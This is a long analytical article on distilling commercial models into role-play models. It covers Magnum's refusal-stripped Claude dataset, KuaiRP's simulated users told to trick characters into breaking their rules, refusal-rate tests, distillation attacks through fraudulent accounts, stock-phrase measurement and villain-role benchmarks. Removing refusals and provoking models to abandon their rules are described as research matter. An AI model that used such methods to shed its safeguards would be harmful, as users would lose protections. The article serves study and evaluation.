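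By the sixth model, the mixture included the dataset "kalo-opus-instruct-22k-no-refusal", according to Anthracite's *magnum-v2-123b*. Judging by its name, it contained about 22,000 instruction examples from Claude Opus, with refusals removed. Other datasets in the series have labels such as "filtered" and "cleaned", but it isn't clear from these what the developers removed.

Removing refusals from a dataset gives the student less reason to learn to refuse from that data. But the filter usually deletes the request along with the refusal, so the student gets no example of Claude agreeing to it. How the student then handles such a request depends largely on its starting model. Two of the larger Magnums started from assistants that Alibaba and the French company Mistral had trained, and an assistant of this kind may already have learned to refuse. The filter also leaves in any of Claude's traits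 that don't show up as refusals.

### Ingredients without a controlled result

Magnum's model cards (the notes developers publish with a model) are good evidence of what Anthracite wanted and used, but they contain no test of whether the models write like Claude, stay in character or refuse less often. The only scores are from general benchmarks. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys simple formatting instructions, the first Magnum scored 76.1, and the 34B model scored 51.2 according to Anthracite's card for it. Neither card gives the starting model's score, and neither score has much to do with prose.

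Even the training recipes are a little uncertain. The text on the page for Anthracite's *magnum-v4-9b* gives two passes over the data, but the training configuration on the same page is set to four.

The system prompt that Anthracite suggests for that model forbids "positivity bias", repetitive output and purple prose unless the character calls for it. These are common complaints about assistants' role-play, and by then several versions in the series had already been trained on Claude's writing. It is unclear from the model card whether the faults had survived that training or the developers just reused a prompt that role-players liked.

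Nobody has published a test that isolates what Claude's text contributed to Magnum. That would require training the same starting model twice on the same prompts, once with Claude's replies and once with another writer's, and having people compare the results blind. Role-players clearly wanted the models, though. OpenRouter's *Magnum v4 72B* lists a later version, built on Qwen2.5 72B, at $5 per million output tokens. Such popularity is most of the public evidence that the approach worked.

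### How KuaiRP's researchers staged their conversations

KuaiRP, a series of small role-play models from the game lab of the Chinese video company Kuaishou, is much better documented. In *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe each stage of training, with scores. They wanted characters for a game set in the world of a novel. The models had to get the details of that world right, keep their replies short and run on a single consumer graphics card.

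They began with 25 characters, 12 from the novel and 13 invented to fit its setting. Each had one profile for male players and one for female players, which made 50 character prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, played the characters.

Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, played the users. The researchers gave it ten user profiles modelled on real internet chat, with heavy emoji, broken sentences, slang and missing punctuation. Just before some of its turns, they also gave it a temporary instruction to be uncooperative, change the subject, ask about something said earlier, or try to trick the character into breaking its rules. Claude therefore had to respond to more than polite questions, which were nearly all that characters in RoleBench and OpenCharacter faced.

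At first every conversation had 15 turns, and the trained model got noticeably worse after about ten. The researchers then varied the length. Instead of the planned 20 conversations of 15 turns, each pairing of character and user got four conversations each of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 turns. The total is 300 turns either way, so including longer conversations cost almost nothing extra.

In the last step, the researchers edited the profiles. A conversation rarely touches on everything in a character's profile, so they compared each item with the character's replies and deleted those that never showed. They call this reverse profile filtering. Suppose Maren's profile mentions her debts, the soldiers who burned her village and a fondness for card games. If only the card games never come up in her replies, they are cut from the profile in that training example. Every remaining line then has some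 visible effect on the dialogue, which should better teach the student model to use the profile.

*TRACE Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the same lab, confirms this problem. It checked 95 published role-play chats against lists of points from the characters' profiles. Only 58% of the points had come up after 25 messages, and 74% after 102.

The filter may also delete useful lines from a profile, since some of the best ones describe what a character won't do. If the profile says Maren never speaks of her dead brother, Claude can follow that instruction without leaving any trace of it in the dialogue. A filter that looks for matching content in her replies would probably remove the line. The researchers don't discuss such cases.

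### Three faults and one reward

The student model was Qwen3-8B, and the researchers also trained a 4B version. Both could already follow instructions and use software tools. The researchers first tried LoRA, which needs less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. This was enough to teach the format and the manner of address, but it taught little about the novel's world, so they trained all the weights instead.

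Supervised fine-tuning left three faults. Replies grew longer as a conversation went on, the markings that separate actions from speech sometimes broke, and the model occasionally copied its own earlier lines word for word. None of these happened every time and a simple program could detect all of them, which made them good targets for reinforcement learning. The model wrote several replies to the same prompt, and a rule scored each one:

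$$r = \min(r_{\text{format}},\, r_{\text{length}},\, r_{\text{diversity}})$$

Each of the three terms is either 0 or 1. The format term is 1 if the reply follows every formatting rule. The length term is 1 if the reply has between 1 and 100 characters outside the action markings, which in Chinese is a few sentences. Taking the minimum means that a reply that fails on any term scores 0. With an average, a reply that copied an earlier line would still score two thirds if its format and length were correct.

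For the diversity term, a program splits the new reply into sentences and compares each with every sentence the character has already spoken in that conversation. It breaks both sentences into pairs of neighbouring characters and calculates

$$J(a,b)=\frac{|G(a)\cap G(b)|}{|G(a)\cup G(b)|}$$

where G(a) is the set of pairs in sentence a. Two sentences of ten characters have nine pairs each, if no pair occurs twice within a sentence. If they share six, there are 9 + 9 − 6 = 12 different pairs altogether, and the similarity is 6/12 = 0.5. The limit is 0.4, so the diversity term is 0, and the whole reply scores 0 however good the rest of it is. With five shared pairs the similarity would be 5/13, or about 0.38, and the reply would pass.

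The rule is crude but works. It checks only the current conversation, so it can't catch a stock phrase that the model uses once in every conversation. It also doesn't score whether the reply suits the character, so a new, brief reply from Maren gets full marks even if it is entirely out of character.

### What the scores show

The researchers tested the models with TRACE Bench, which is considerably closer to real role-play than a list of questions. It turns a character's profile into a checklist, and another model plays a user who steers the conversation so that each item comes up. One test character is Mateo Vilar, an accountant at the port of Barcelona, whose cousin wants him to release a shipment now and deal with the tax later. The checklist includes whether he notices an altered figure and whether he offers her a legal way round the problem. A single violation fails an item permanently,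 even if the model behaved correctly earlier.

Qwen3.6-27B, the model that plays the user, also marks the checklist. Its marks agreed with the majority of seven human annotators on 558 of 600 items.

| Model | Consistency, characters from the game's world | Diversity, same characters | Length, same characters | Consistency, general test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 85.1 | 61.5 | 93.8 | 85.3 |
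| After fine-tuning on Claude's dialogue | 90.9 | 88.1 | 77.3 | 86.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.6 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 86.0 |
| Final KuaiRP 8B | 92.1 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 86.1 |
| M2-HER | 89.2 | 98.9 | 96.4 | 87.8 |

Consistency is the share of checklist items about the character that the model satisfied. Fine-tuning on Claude's dialogue raised it by almost six points for characters from the game's world but by less than one point on the general test, so at this size the model mostly learned that world and its cast. The 4B model started out much weaker, and its score on the general test rose from 75.3 to 80.1, so Claude's examples can teach a small model something about role-play in general.

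Reinforcement learning fixed the problems with length and repetition, as expected, because the test and the reward measure them in almost the same way. It did not change character consistency.

The gain from profile filtering is smaller than the researchers suggest. Consistency was 90.9 with the filter and 89.2 without it for the 8B model, and 86.8 with it and 86.5 without it for the 4B model. Each figure is an average over five runs, with standard deviations between 1.5 and 3.8 points, so chance could easily produce differences of this size. Both models scored lower with the filter on remembering what the user had said, though those scores vary even more. The filter is sensible and may well help a little.

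M2-HER, from the Chinese company MiniMax, is the only commercial role-play model in the comparison. KuaiRP 8B beat it by about three points on characters from the game's world, more than variation between runs would normally produce. But unlike M2-HER, KuaiRP had trained on that world. On the general test, M2-HER led by 1.8 points. The researchers' claim to match the best commercial role-play models is fair within their own setting.

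Commercial assistants do better than either. *TRACE Bench* ranks 26 models by a weighted total in which consistency counts for 45%. M2-HER scored 91.0, Claude Sonnet 4.6 94.7 and GPT-5.5 95.3. *TRACE Bench* doesn't rank KuaiRP, but applying the same weights to its general scores gives the 8B model 91.2, up from 89.7 before role-play training. Nearly all of the gain comes from less repetition. Magnum isn't ranked either. The closest model in the ranking is L3-8B-Stheno-v3.2, a role-play model that shares its name with one of Magnum's datasets. It scored 74.3, mainly because of low language scores, but much of the test is in Chinese, which may have hurt models trained mostly on English.

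Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the teacher, appears in none of these results. Readers can't tell how much of its skill the student picked up.

These rankings are hard to reconcile with a general claim that assistants make poor role-players. An assistant that follows instructions well will also follow a character profile well, and that is what a checklist measures. The lab acknowledges in both papers that a checklist misses a good deal. A model can satisfy every item and still be dull, and the KuaiRP researchers write that being interesting often matters more than being accurate. Anthracite copied Claude's prose to make its models more interesting, but neither project measured that quality.

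### Refusals that the developers wanted

Anthracite filtered out Claude's refusals, but Kuaishou's researchers wanted them, because a game company doesn't want its characters discussing politics or writing pornography with players. They had some of the simulated users try to provoke the characters, and used Claude's responses as training data.

The researchers then tested the student on single risky requests, each attached to a character profile. After fine-tuning, the 8B model avoided political topics 97.7% of the time, up from 82.0%. On attempts to talk it out of its role or its rules, its score rose from 42.5% to 73.5%. The rise for sexual requests was small, since the model already refused 95.2% of them before training. M2-HER scored 66.2% on the attempts to talk it out of its role or rules and 78.4% on politics.

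This is the clearest evidence so far that a student model can learn to refuse from a commercial model's role-play. It is much stronger evidence than the toxicity scores in the ChatGPT experiments, because these tests counted refusals directly. But the researchers chose users who would provoke refusals, so the result doesn't show how many refusals a student would learn from ordinary scenes. They also didn't test whether KuaiRP refuses harmless scenes, so a model that had become too cautious to play a smuggler could score just as well.

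The two projects suggest that refusals are the most controllable of the three limits. Both teams used Claude, but Magnum's team selected against refusals while KuaiRP's asked for them. KuaiRP's scores show that asking worked. For Magnum, the only evidence is the label on the dataset.

### Losing the tools and getting them back

Game characters may also need to use software tools, for example to hand the player an item. Fine-tuning on role-play badly damaged this skill.

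| Stage of the 8B model | Tool use, overall | Several tool calls at once | Knowledge of the game's world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 24.8 | 93.0 | 1.9 |
| After fine-tuning | 12.5 | 0.5 | 38.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 12.6 | 0.5 | 34.3 |
| After the first repair stage | 24.8 | 93.0 | 9.5 |
| Final KuaiRP 8B | 24.8 | 93.5 | 32.9 |

After training, the model could almost never make several tool calls at once, which it had previously done almost perfectly. Its score for recognising when none of the available tools suited a request fell from 79.7% to 9.0%. Training on 25 characters from one novel had shifted the weights too far towards conversation.

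The repair reverses the usual order. The researchers went back to the original, undamaged Qwen3-8B and made it the student, with the role-play model as its teacher. In the first stage, the student writes its own reply and the teacher rates each token by

$$r_t = \log \nu(y_t) - \log \pi(y_t)$$

where ν is the teacher's probability for the token and π is the student's, both given everything before it. If the student gave a word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher only 0.05, the score is about −2.3, and training makes that word less likely. Where the two already agree, the score is near zero and little changes. Because the student learns only from text that it would write anyway, it keeps most of what it knew, including how to use tools.

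That gentleness is also the method's weakness. The original model never mentions the novel's places and people, so the teacher cannot reinforce them, and the score for knowledge of the game's world fell from 34.3 to 9.5. The second stage restored most of this knowledge by using only conversations about that world and pushing the student towards the teacher's most probable next tokens, including ones the student would not have chosen.

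The researchers added one refinement. When a student's reply has wandered far from anything the teacher would write, the teacher's advice on the next word is unreliable, so they gave such positions less weight:

$$w = \max(0.05,\, e^{-0.1\,c})$$

Here c is the total disagreement between the two models so far in the reply. At c = 10 the weight is about 0.37, and from about 30 onwards it stays at 0.05. The researchers credit this weighting with restoring knowledge of the game's world, but the 8B model scores 32.9 with or without it. The 4B model improved from 17.1 to 20.0.

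The repair also matters for provenance, because the final KuaiRP learned from a Qwen model that had learned from Claude. A label naming only its last teacher would omit Claude. Yet the final KuaiRP's refusal scores are as high as those of the model trained directly on Claude's dialogue, and higher on attempts to break its role.

When the Kuaishou researchers repeated the procedure with Qwen3.5-9B, a newer open model, they got no reliable improvement, because that model already kept to its characters very well. They concluded that their year-old dialogue from Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become outdated. Liu and colleagues had warned that a teacher model's skill would limit its students, and Kuaishou reached that limit once the starting model could already do what the dialogue was meant to teach.

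### Permission to train on Claude's answers

Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* says that customers own what Claude writes for them but may not use it to train models that compete with Anthropic's. They may train tools for classifying, searching or summarising text, but they need Anthropic's written agreement to train general chatbots or models for open-ended writing, which seem to include role-play models. Anthropic's earlier commercial terms had a similar rule, and the company describes such limits as standard in the industry. One of its reasons is that models trained on Claude's answers won't have Claude's safety measures, which is a reasonable worry about a dataset labelled "no-refusal". KuaiRP is a partial exception, since it refused more after training on Claude's writing.

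In 2026 the argument moved from terms of service to national security. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, though it called distillation itself a legitimate and widely used method (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a long debate over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026). In September, a joint advisory on distillation by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies, including Alibaba and MiniMax but not Kuaishou. By October, new defences had cut the data that distillers collected by around 90 to 99%, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation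 attacks* (2026). The campaigns that Anthropic described in February targeted reasoning, coding and tool use, and it didn't mention role-play. But the agencies say that Alibaba used distillation from American models to improve its Qwen models. If they are right, the "untrained" Qwen in KuaiRP's tables may already have learned from Claude.

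## Stock phrases and sentence habits in model-written role-play

Role-players call the kind of prose that Anthracite's system prompt tried to forbid "slop". In *Sukino Guides*, a players' handbook updated in April 2026, Sukino blames some of it on players who put little effort into their own turns, and urges them to remove anything they dislike immediately. Acting quickly makes sense because a phrase left in the chat becomes part of the text that the model continues, so it is more likely to come back.

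Posts on Google's developer forum give examples. In *Feedback*, a user complains that Gemini 3.1 keeps mentioning raspy voices and the smell of ozone, both within and across sessions, even when the instructions forbid repetition. In sessions of more than 50,000 tokens, it also keeps restating traits the reader already knows. *Gemini 3 Preview First Impressions and Creative Writingv2* says the model "softens any type of grit the character had". *Anger inducing writing and lack of prompt adhearence* quotes a reply in which a click tears through a quiet cabin "like a brick to the face". Other common complaints are stock names, characters who are all equally polite, and scenes that end too neatly.

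The posts come from a few unhappy users of one company's models, so they can't show how common the faults are. But developers use commercial models like Gemini as teachers. If the users are right, the faults are in the teacher's writing before any student model trains on it.

### Counting a phrase against human writing

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, turned the complaint about stock phrases into a number. They had each model write 2,000 pieces from story prompts posted on Reddit, then compared how often a word or short phrase p appeared there and in human writing:

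$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{model}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

They removed very common words from the phrases first, so "voice barely above a whisper" becomes "voice barely whisper".

If a model's stories contain a phrase 60 times in 100,000 three-word sequences, and human texts contain it 5 times in 10 million, the frequencies are 0.0006 and 0.0000005. The ratio is 1,200, close to the 1,192 that Paech and colleagues measured for "heart hammered ribs" in stories by Gemma 3 12B. If the human texts had contained the phrase 10 times, the ratio would have been 600. Because the largest ratios can depend on a handful of human uses, only their rough size means much.

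The most extreme ratio was for the name Elara, which Gemma used 85,513 times as often as people do. Ratios for single words are less reliable than those for phrases because the human figures for words come from a general frequency list. Stories contain "muttered" and "nodded" more often than news or encyclopedia articles do, whoever writes them. The phrase ratios use a fairer comparison, with human stories from Reddit and out-of-copyright books, but this leaves out most modern commercial fiction, which may also mention hammering hearts often.

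Given 96 prompts, Mistral Small 3.1 produced "eyes never leaving" 102 times and "voice barely whisper" 62 times. KuaiRP's repetition reward covers only a single conversation, so it would miss most of this repetition.

Many models also share the same phrases. Paech and colleagues listed the 40 three-word phrases that each of 67 models overused most. "Voice barely whisper" was on 69% of the lists, and "smile playing lips" was on 43%. Some models used the sentence pattern "It's not X, it's Y" about six times as often as human writers did.

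### How far the phrases can be reduced

Paech and colleagues report that listing forbidden words in the prompt works poorly and may backfire, which fits the complaint in *Feedback*. They tried two other methods.

Their sampler watches the text as the model writes it. When a banned phrase appears, the program goes back to the start of the phrase, lowers the probability of its first token and lets the model choose again. The new probability is

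$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

where s sets the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. In the researchers' example, the user has asked for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" is on the banned list. With s at 0.2, its probability falls from 0.99 to 0.0099. No other word is remotely as likely at that point, so "tapestry" still gets through. In an ordinary story, where many words would do, the same ban would usually keep it out.

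At full strength, the sampler removed every banned pattern, and writing-quality scores rose slightly. However, output slowed by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000, because the sampler kept backtracking.

The other method trains the model to avoid the phrases, using examples from the sampler. For example, after "Once upon a time, Princess", training makes "Elara" less likely and names such as Nadia and Freya more likely, while penalties keep the probabilities of all other words close to their old values. The researchers call this method final token preference optimization (FTPO). They compared it with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

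| Gemma 3 12B | Banned patterns | Reduction in their use | Writing quality | Long-story score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | – | – | 67.8 | 51.3 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 |

FTPO reduced quality only slightly. The drop of almost four points on long stories may be chance, since the longer list of banned patterns caused no drop. Llama 3.3 70B was more easily damaged, so the researchers trained only its final layer, and the reduction was 66%.

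Models gave all the quality scores, GPT-5 for general writing and Claude Sonnet 4 for long stories, and the researchers ask for a repeat with human raters. Model judges may not notice when equally tired phrases replace the banned ones. The researchers run their process at least twice because new stock phrases emerge once the old ones are banned. For example, a model that can no longer write that a heart hammers against ribs can still write that it pounds in a chest, and "heart pounding chest" is on a quarter of the 67 lists.

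### Eight game sessions without people

In *Collaborative Storytelling and LLM*, Maisto (2025) examined whether different characters sound different, which counting phrases doesn't show. Four copies of Llama 3 8B played Dungeons & Dragons together. One was the game master, who describes the world and plays its minor characters. The others played Grog, Pike and Vax from *Critical Role*, a web series in which people play the game on camera. Maisto compared eight of these sessions, averaging about 10,700 tokens, with eight *Critical Role* transcripts, averaging about 31,200, and with novels and recorded conversations.

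In four of the model's sessions, a villager named Grimbold warns the heroes of danger. He is an innkeeper in two and a blacksmith in the other two. Maisto suggests that the name comes from Dungeons & Dragons material online, where a "Grimbold Ironfist" is a common minor character. But all four sessions used the same adventure, and Grimbold appears in none of the model's other sessions, so the model may tend to produce the name in response to that particular prompt rather than in role-play generally.

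The model's players had obviously different mannerisms. Grog spoke broken English and referred to himself by name, and Vax was always sceptical, but the sentences were much alike. The human game master used 1.65 subordinate clauses per sentence and the human players 0.63, so narration and speech were easy to tell apart. The model used 3.72 as game master and 3.01 as the players. Its players also narrated their own gestures and tones of voice in stereotyped detail, while the human players mostly just said what they wanted to do.

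About 8% of the verbs in the human sessions were in the past tense, compared with 1% in the model's. Maisto's explanation is that people kept referring to their characters' histories, while the model kept to the current action. A Maren written this way would rarely mention the soldiers who burned her village.

Maisto also measured cohesion, using the rate of linking words such as "because" and "then", weighted by type. This rate was 16.3 in the model's sessions and 22.0 in the human sessions, so the model's was about a quarter lower. The resulting cohesion scores, 0.007 and 0.105, exaggerate the difference to fifteenfold because they come from a logarithm that approaches zero for values like the model's.

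The sessions aren't enough to settle the complaint about tidy endings. Their closing events varied a good deal, but a program stopped each session at a fixed limit, so many may not have reached a real ending. The comparison also uses a single small model and compares its text with the speech of experienced performers. Typed role-play, like that of PIPPA's users, might resemble the model's writing more than the *Critical Role* cast's speech does.

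### A negotiation rated turn by turn

Conversation length matters too, as the complaint about 50,000-token sessions suggests. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, tested its effect using a training company's negotiation role-play. The company's writers had scripted 23 replies for the character. Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on 90 selected training scenarios, wrote an alternative to each. Each of 38 raters saw about half of the turns, with the two replies in random order. They chose the reply that fitted better, then rated both on six measures.

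Ratings of the human replies rose slightly as the conversation went on, while those of the model's replies fell. For overall quality, rated from 1 to 5, the gap shifted in favour of the human replies by 0.029 points per turn, or about 0.6 points over 23 turns. But average ratings did not differ significantly on five of the six measures, and the model did better on the sixth, use of the scenario's facts.

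The raters' choices only partly match this. Most raters preferred the human reply in 20 of the 23 turns, but that preference didn't grow significantly over the conversation. The model's best result, 68% of the votes, came as late as turn 19. When Gemini 2.0 Flash rated three longer scenarios, the gap again moved in favour of the human replies, but the shift narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The user's lines also followed the company's script, which suited the replies its writers had planned.

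This decline is hard to blame on a commercial teacher model. The researchers list the base version of Llama 3, which lacks Meta's assistant training, and the fine-tuning data came from the company's own scenarios. A small model may lose track of a long conversation regardless of who wrote its training text.

### ChatGPT as a boss and a classmate

*ChatGPT Role-play Dataset* (Tao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on politeness and length. It covers 85 conversations that 57 people held with GPT-3.5 in March and April 2023. Some people chatted with the model normally, and others asked it to play a boss called Lisa or a French exchange student called Florian. Linguists labelled each reply as natural or gave the main reason it wasn't.

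The linguists judged only 5.6% of the replies in ordinary chat to be natural, compared with 52% of the boss's replies and 47% of the classmate's. Much of the improvement came from telling ChatGPT in the role-play prompts not to say it was an AI, because the most common fault in ordinary chat was some version of "As an AI language model". The remaining fault was mostly wordiness. The linguists marked 28% of the boss's replies and 41% of the classmate's as too long, and Florian asked more questions than people could answer. Some replies were also too formal or too eager to help.

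ChatGPT scored consistently positive on an automatic measure of sentiment in every setting. This is weak evidence that it is uniformly polite, since a request to a boss and a first chat with a classmate both call for good manners. The experiment does show that a short instruction can remove one assistant habit almost completely while leaving others in place.

### How researchers find a teacher's habits in a student

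A student model's sentences can also show which model taught it. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) looked for sequences of parts of speech, such as verb, pronoun, verb. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) built on this method to identify teachers even after a student has had further training.

They define a model's signature as a set of such sequences that it uses more often than other models do. Qwen3 8B's signature in mathematics includes the pattern in "Let me start", which also fits "let me try" and "let me check". The method records grammar rather than words, so replacing "start" with "begin" doesn't hide the habit.

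To trace a student, the researchers give it and several possible teachers the same prompts. A program labels each word's part of speech and counts all sequences of three to five labels. Averaging the counts over a candidate's answers gives its profile. The program then discards the 15% of sequences whose rates vary least between candidates, since these can't help tell them apart.

Raw distance from a profile would be misleading, because some models write in a way that is close to everyone's. The researchers therefore score a student S against a candidate teacher T by

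$$Z(S,T)=\frac{1}{\sigma(T)}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\delta_i(S,T)-\mu_i(T)\bigr]$$

where δ with the subscript i is the distance between the student's answer to prompt i and the candidate's profile, μ is the average distance of the other candidates' answers to that prompt, σ is the spread of those distances, and N is the number of prompts. The candidate with the lowest score is the likeliest teacher.

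Suppose a student's distance is 0.30 from candidate A and 0.28 from candidate B. Other models average 0.40 from A, with a spread of 0.05, and 0.30 from B, with a spread of 0.04. The student's scores are −2 for A and −0.5 for B. A is the better guess because the student is unusually close to A, while almost all models are close to B. If the two lowest scores are too close together, the method doesn't pick a candidate.

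Jang and colleagues tested the new method on twelve public models descended from students of DeepSeek-R1, all of which other groups had trained further, mostly by reinforcement learning. The method identified R1 from ten candidates for all twelve models, with either mathematics or conversation prompts. The earlier method identified R1 for nine models with mathematics prompts and one with conversation prompts. The new method also correctly found that the two base models, from before the distillation, did not resemble R1.

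In a stricter test, the researchers trained small student models themselves and allowed the method to give no answer. It identified the teacher of 18 out of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 out of 19 trained on conversation. When they removed the true teacher from the candidates, it never named another model.

Identifying the teacher was much less accurate when the candidates included its close relatives, and enough later fine-tuning can hide a teacher completely. A model with no detectable Claude signature may therefore still have been trained on Claude's text. The tests also didn't include role-play, where a character's voice might hide the teacher's grammar or might leave it in place, as with Llama's Grog and Vax.

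### Inheritance and its rivals

Similar habits in two models don't prove that one learned from the other's text. Both could have picked them up in preference training, in which developers reward answers that people or other models prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traced biases in the models that score these answers to the data those models were trained on, and found that the process can magnify small quirks. If raters slightly prefer vivid sentences, training could make a model overuse details such as a hammering heart.

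Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied this explanation for overused words. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on the "not X but Y" construction, summarises their research into words such as "delve". Juzek and Ward found no evidence that the models' architecture, the method of choosing tokens or the raw training data caused the overuse. Their model comparisons were consistent with preference training as the cause, but they left the question open.

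Pretraining is the other rival explanation. Recent base models were trained on a great deal of model-written text, and Maisto's explanation for Grimbold requires only human-written text. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore looks for each model's habits in pretrained models, before later training adds other influences. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) found such habits in base models. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, they trained a program to recognise which of four base models had written a text, and it was right 87.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

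The same researchers ran the experiments that best separate these causes. They fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. Their program's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning on the same data had hidden most of the difference left by pretraining.

They then reversed the design by fine-tuning one base model, Qwen2.5 7B, separately on answers from the assistant versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same prompts. The program could tell the two students apart 98.9% of the time. The difference can't come from pretraining, because both students started from the same weights, or from preference training of the students, because they had only supervised fine-tuning. Consistent with this, Jang and colleagues found that across thirteen published series of training checkpoints,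 the teacher's signature appeared during distillation and remained after later preference training and reinforcement learning.

So fine-tuning data can pass on a teacher's habits by itself. Preference training could still be the original cause. A commercial model might acquire a habit from its raters' tastes, and models fine-tuned on its text might then acquire it without any preference training of their own.

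The evidence is weaker for the phrases that players complain about most. Sun and Jang's methods both depend on differences between models, but "voice barely whisper" is on the lists of more than two thirds of the models that Paech and colleagues examined. A phrase that common could come from a few widely copied teachers, from similar preference training or from the same novels. The 2023 experiments avoided this problem for lists and summaries by measuring LLaMA's style before and after it trained on ChatGPT's answers. A similar test for stock phrases would train one copy of a base model as old as LLaMA on role-play written by people and another on role-play written by a commercial model, then compare how often each copy uses the phrases.

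## Villains: how well commercial models play them, and what villain dialogue does to safety

Counting stock phrases can't show how well a model writes villains. A model could avoid every stock phrase and still write a torturer who relents, and a student model trained on its scenes would learn to write only that kind of torturer. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how well commercial and open models play villains. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese company Tencent, suspected that safety training makes it harder for models to play selfish or cruel characters, even in fiction.

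### Eight hundred characters at four moral levels

The Moral RolePlay test reuses scenes from CoSER, the dataset drawn from novels. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled each character with personality traits from a list of 77 and one of four moral levels, from paragon to villain.

Villains make up only 2.6% of the 54,591 character portrayals the researchers kept, so a student model trained on CoSER gets little practice at playing them, even though novelists wrote most of the lines. For the test, the researchers drew 200 characters from each level, across 325 scenes.

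The model under test receives a character profile, a scene and an instruction that begins "You are an expert actor". The model must keep all of its output in the character's persona and tone. The researchers chose this wording to present the task as a performance, so that a low score would reflect poor acting rather than a refusal. They don't report how often models still refused.

A model judge then lists each place where the character's speech, actions or thoughts don't fit the assigned traits, and gives each lapse a severity from 1 to 5. The score is

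$$S = 5 - 0.5\,D - 0.1\,D_m + 0.15\,T$$

where D is the sum of the severities, D with the subscript m is the largest single one, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. Suppose a model plays Maren for four turns. The judge deducts 3 points because she lets the fugitive cross for nothing, and 2 because she confides her debts to a stranger. D is 5, the largest deduction is 3, and the score is 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8.

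The last term allows for longer parts, as in CoSER's score. Four turns add 0.6 points, about as much as the whole difference the researchers found between paragons and villains. The comparison therefore depends on heroes and villains speaking about equally often, or on the bonus being about the right size. The researchers don't report how many turns there were at each level.

### The drop at selfish characters

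| Moral level | Who belongs to it | Share of the full dataset | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paragon | Selfless characters, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | Well-meaning characters with faults or questionable methods | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| Egoist | Characters who put themselves first without necessarily wishing anyone harm | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| Villain | Characters who set out to hurt others, such as the boy king Joffrey Baratheon | 2.6% | 2.62 |

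Scores fall at every step, but most of the fall, 0.43 points, comes between flawed heroes and egoists. They drop only another 0.09 from egoists to villains, so malice seems to add little difficulty once a character is selfish. Maren, who wants the fugitive's boots but isn't a villain, would therefore probably be hard to play too.

GLM-4.6 scored highest at playing villains, with 2.96, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored lowest, with 2.33. This 0.63 gap is slightly larger than the average gap between paragon and villain scores, so the choice of model matters about as much as the type of character.

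Among villains' negative traits, hypocrisy (3.55 on average), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52) drew the largest deductions. Across the whole test, the average deduction was 3.41 for negative traits, 3.23 for neutral ones and 3.16 for positive ones.

One scene shows why the judge deducts points. Maeve, an ancient and manipulative queen, wants to get into the tower of the powerful, paranoid King Erawan. In the novel, she tries to seduce him by taking on other women's shapes, and he turns her down. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of hints and half-offers, and the judge deducted 8 points. Claude Opus 4.1, with its reasoning mode on, wrote a shouting match in which Maeve calls Erawan a fool, he threatens to send her back in pieces, and both give away secrets. The judge deducted 16 points. Yi and colleagues say models often fail this way, replacing cunning with plain aggression.

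Two changes to the procedure barely affected villains' scores. Villains averaged 2.60 when the prompt told the model that it was playing the character and 2.61 when the prompt said it was the character. Letting seven models reason before answering lowered the villain average from 2.59 to 2.57. The researchers suggest that reasoning may make a model more cautious, but a difference of 0.02 is probably too small to need an explanation.

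### Is safety training the cause?

Yi and colleagues conclude that safety training makes models worse at playing villains. Some of the heaviest deductions were for deceit and selfishness, the opposite of the honesty and helpfulness that companies train into their models. The researchers also point to Claude, which has a reputation for strong safety training. Its four entries ranked between 10th and 16th of 18 on villains, though all were at or near the top of Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between chatbots' answers.

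The study can't establish this, because it compares finished models that differ in many ways besides their safety training. The researchers didn't train anything, and they didn't measure how much safety training each model had received. Their own detailed results also fit the explanation poorly. These are the scores for the seven models that can run with or without reasoning, with reasoning off:

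| Model | Paragons | Egoists | Villains | Fall from paragons to villains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.23 | 2.63 | 2.48 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.15 | 2.53 | 2.43 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.19 | 2.53 | 2.48 | 0.71 |
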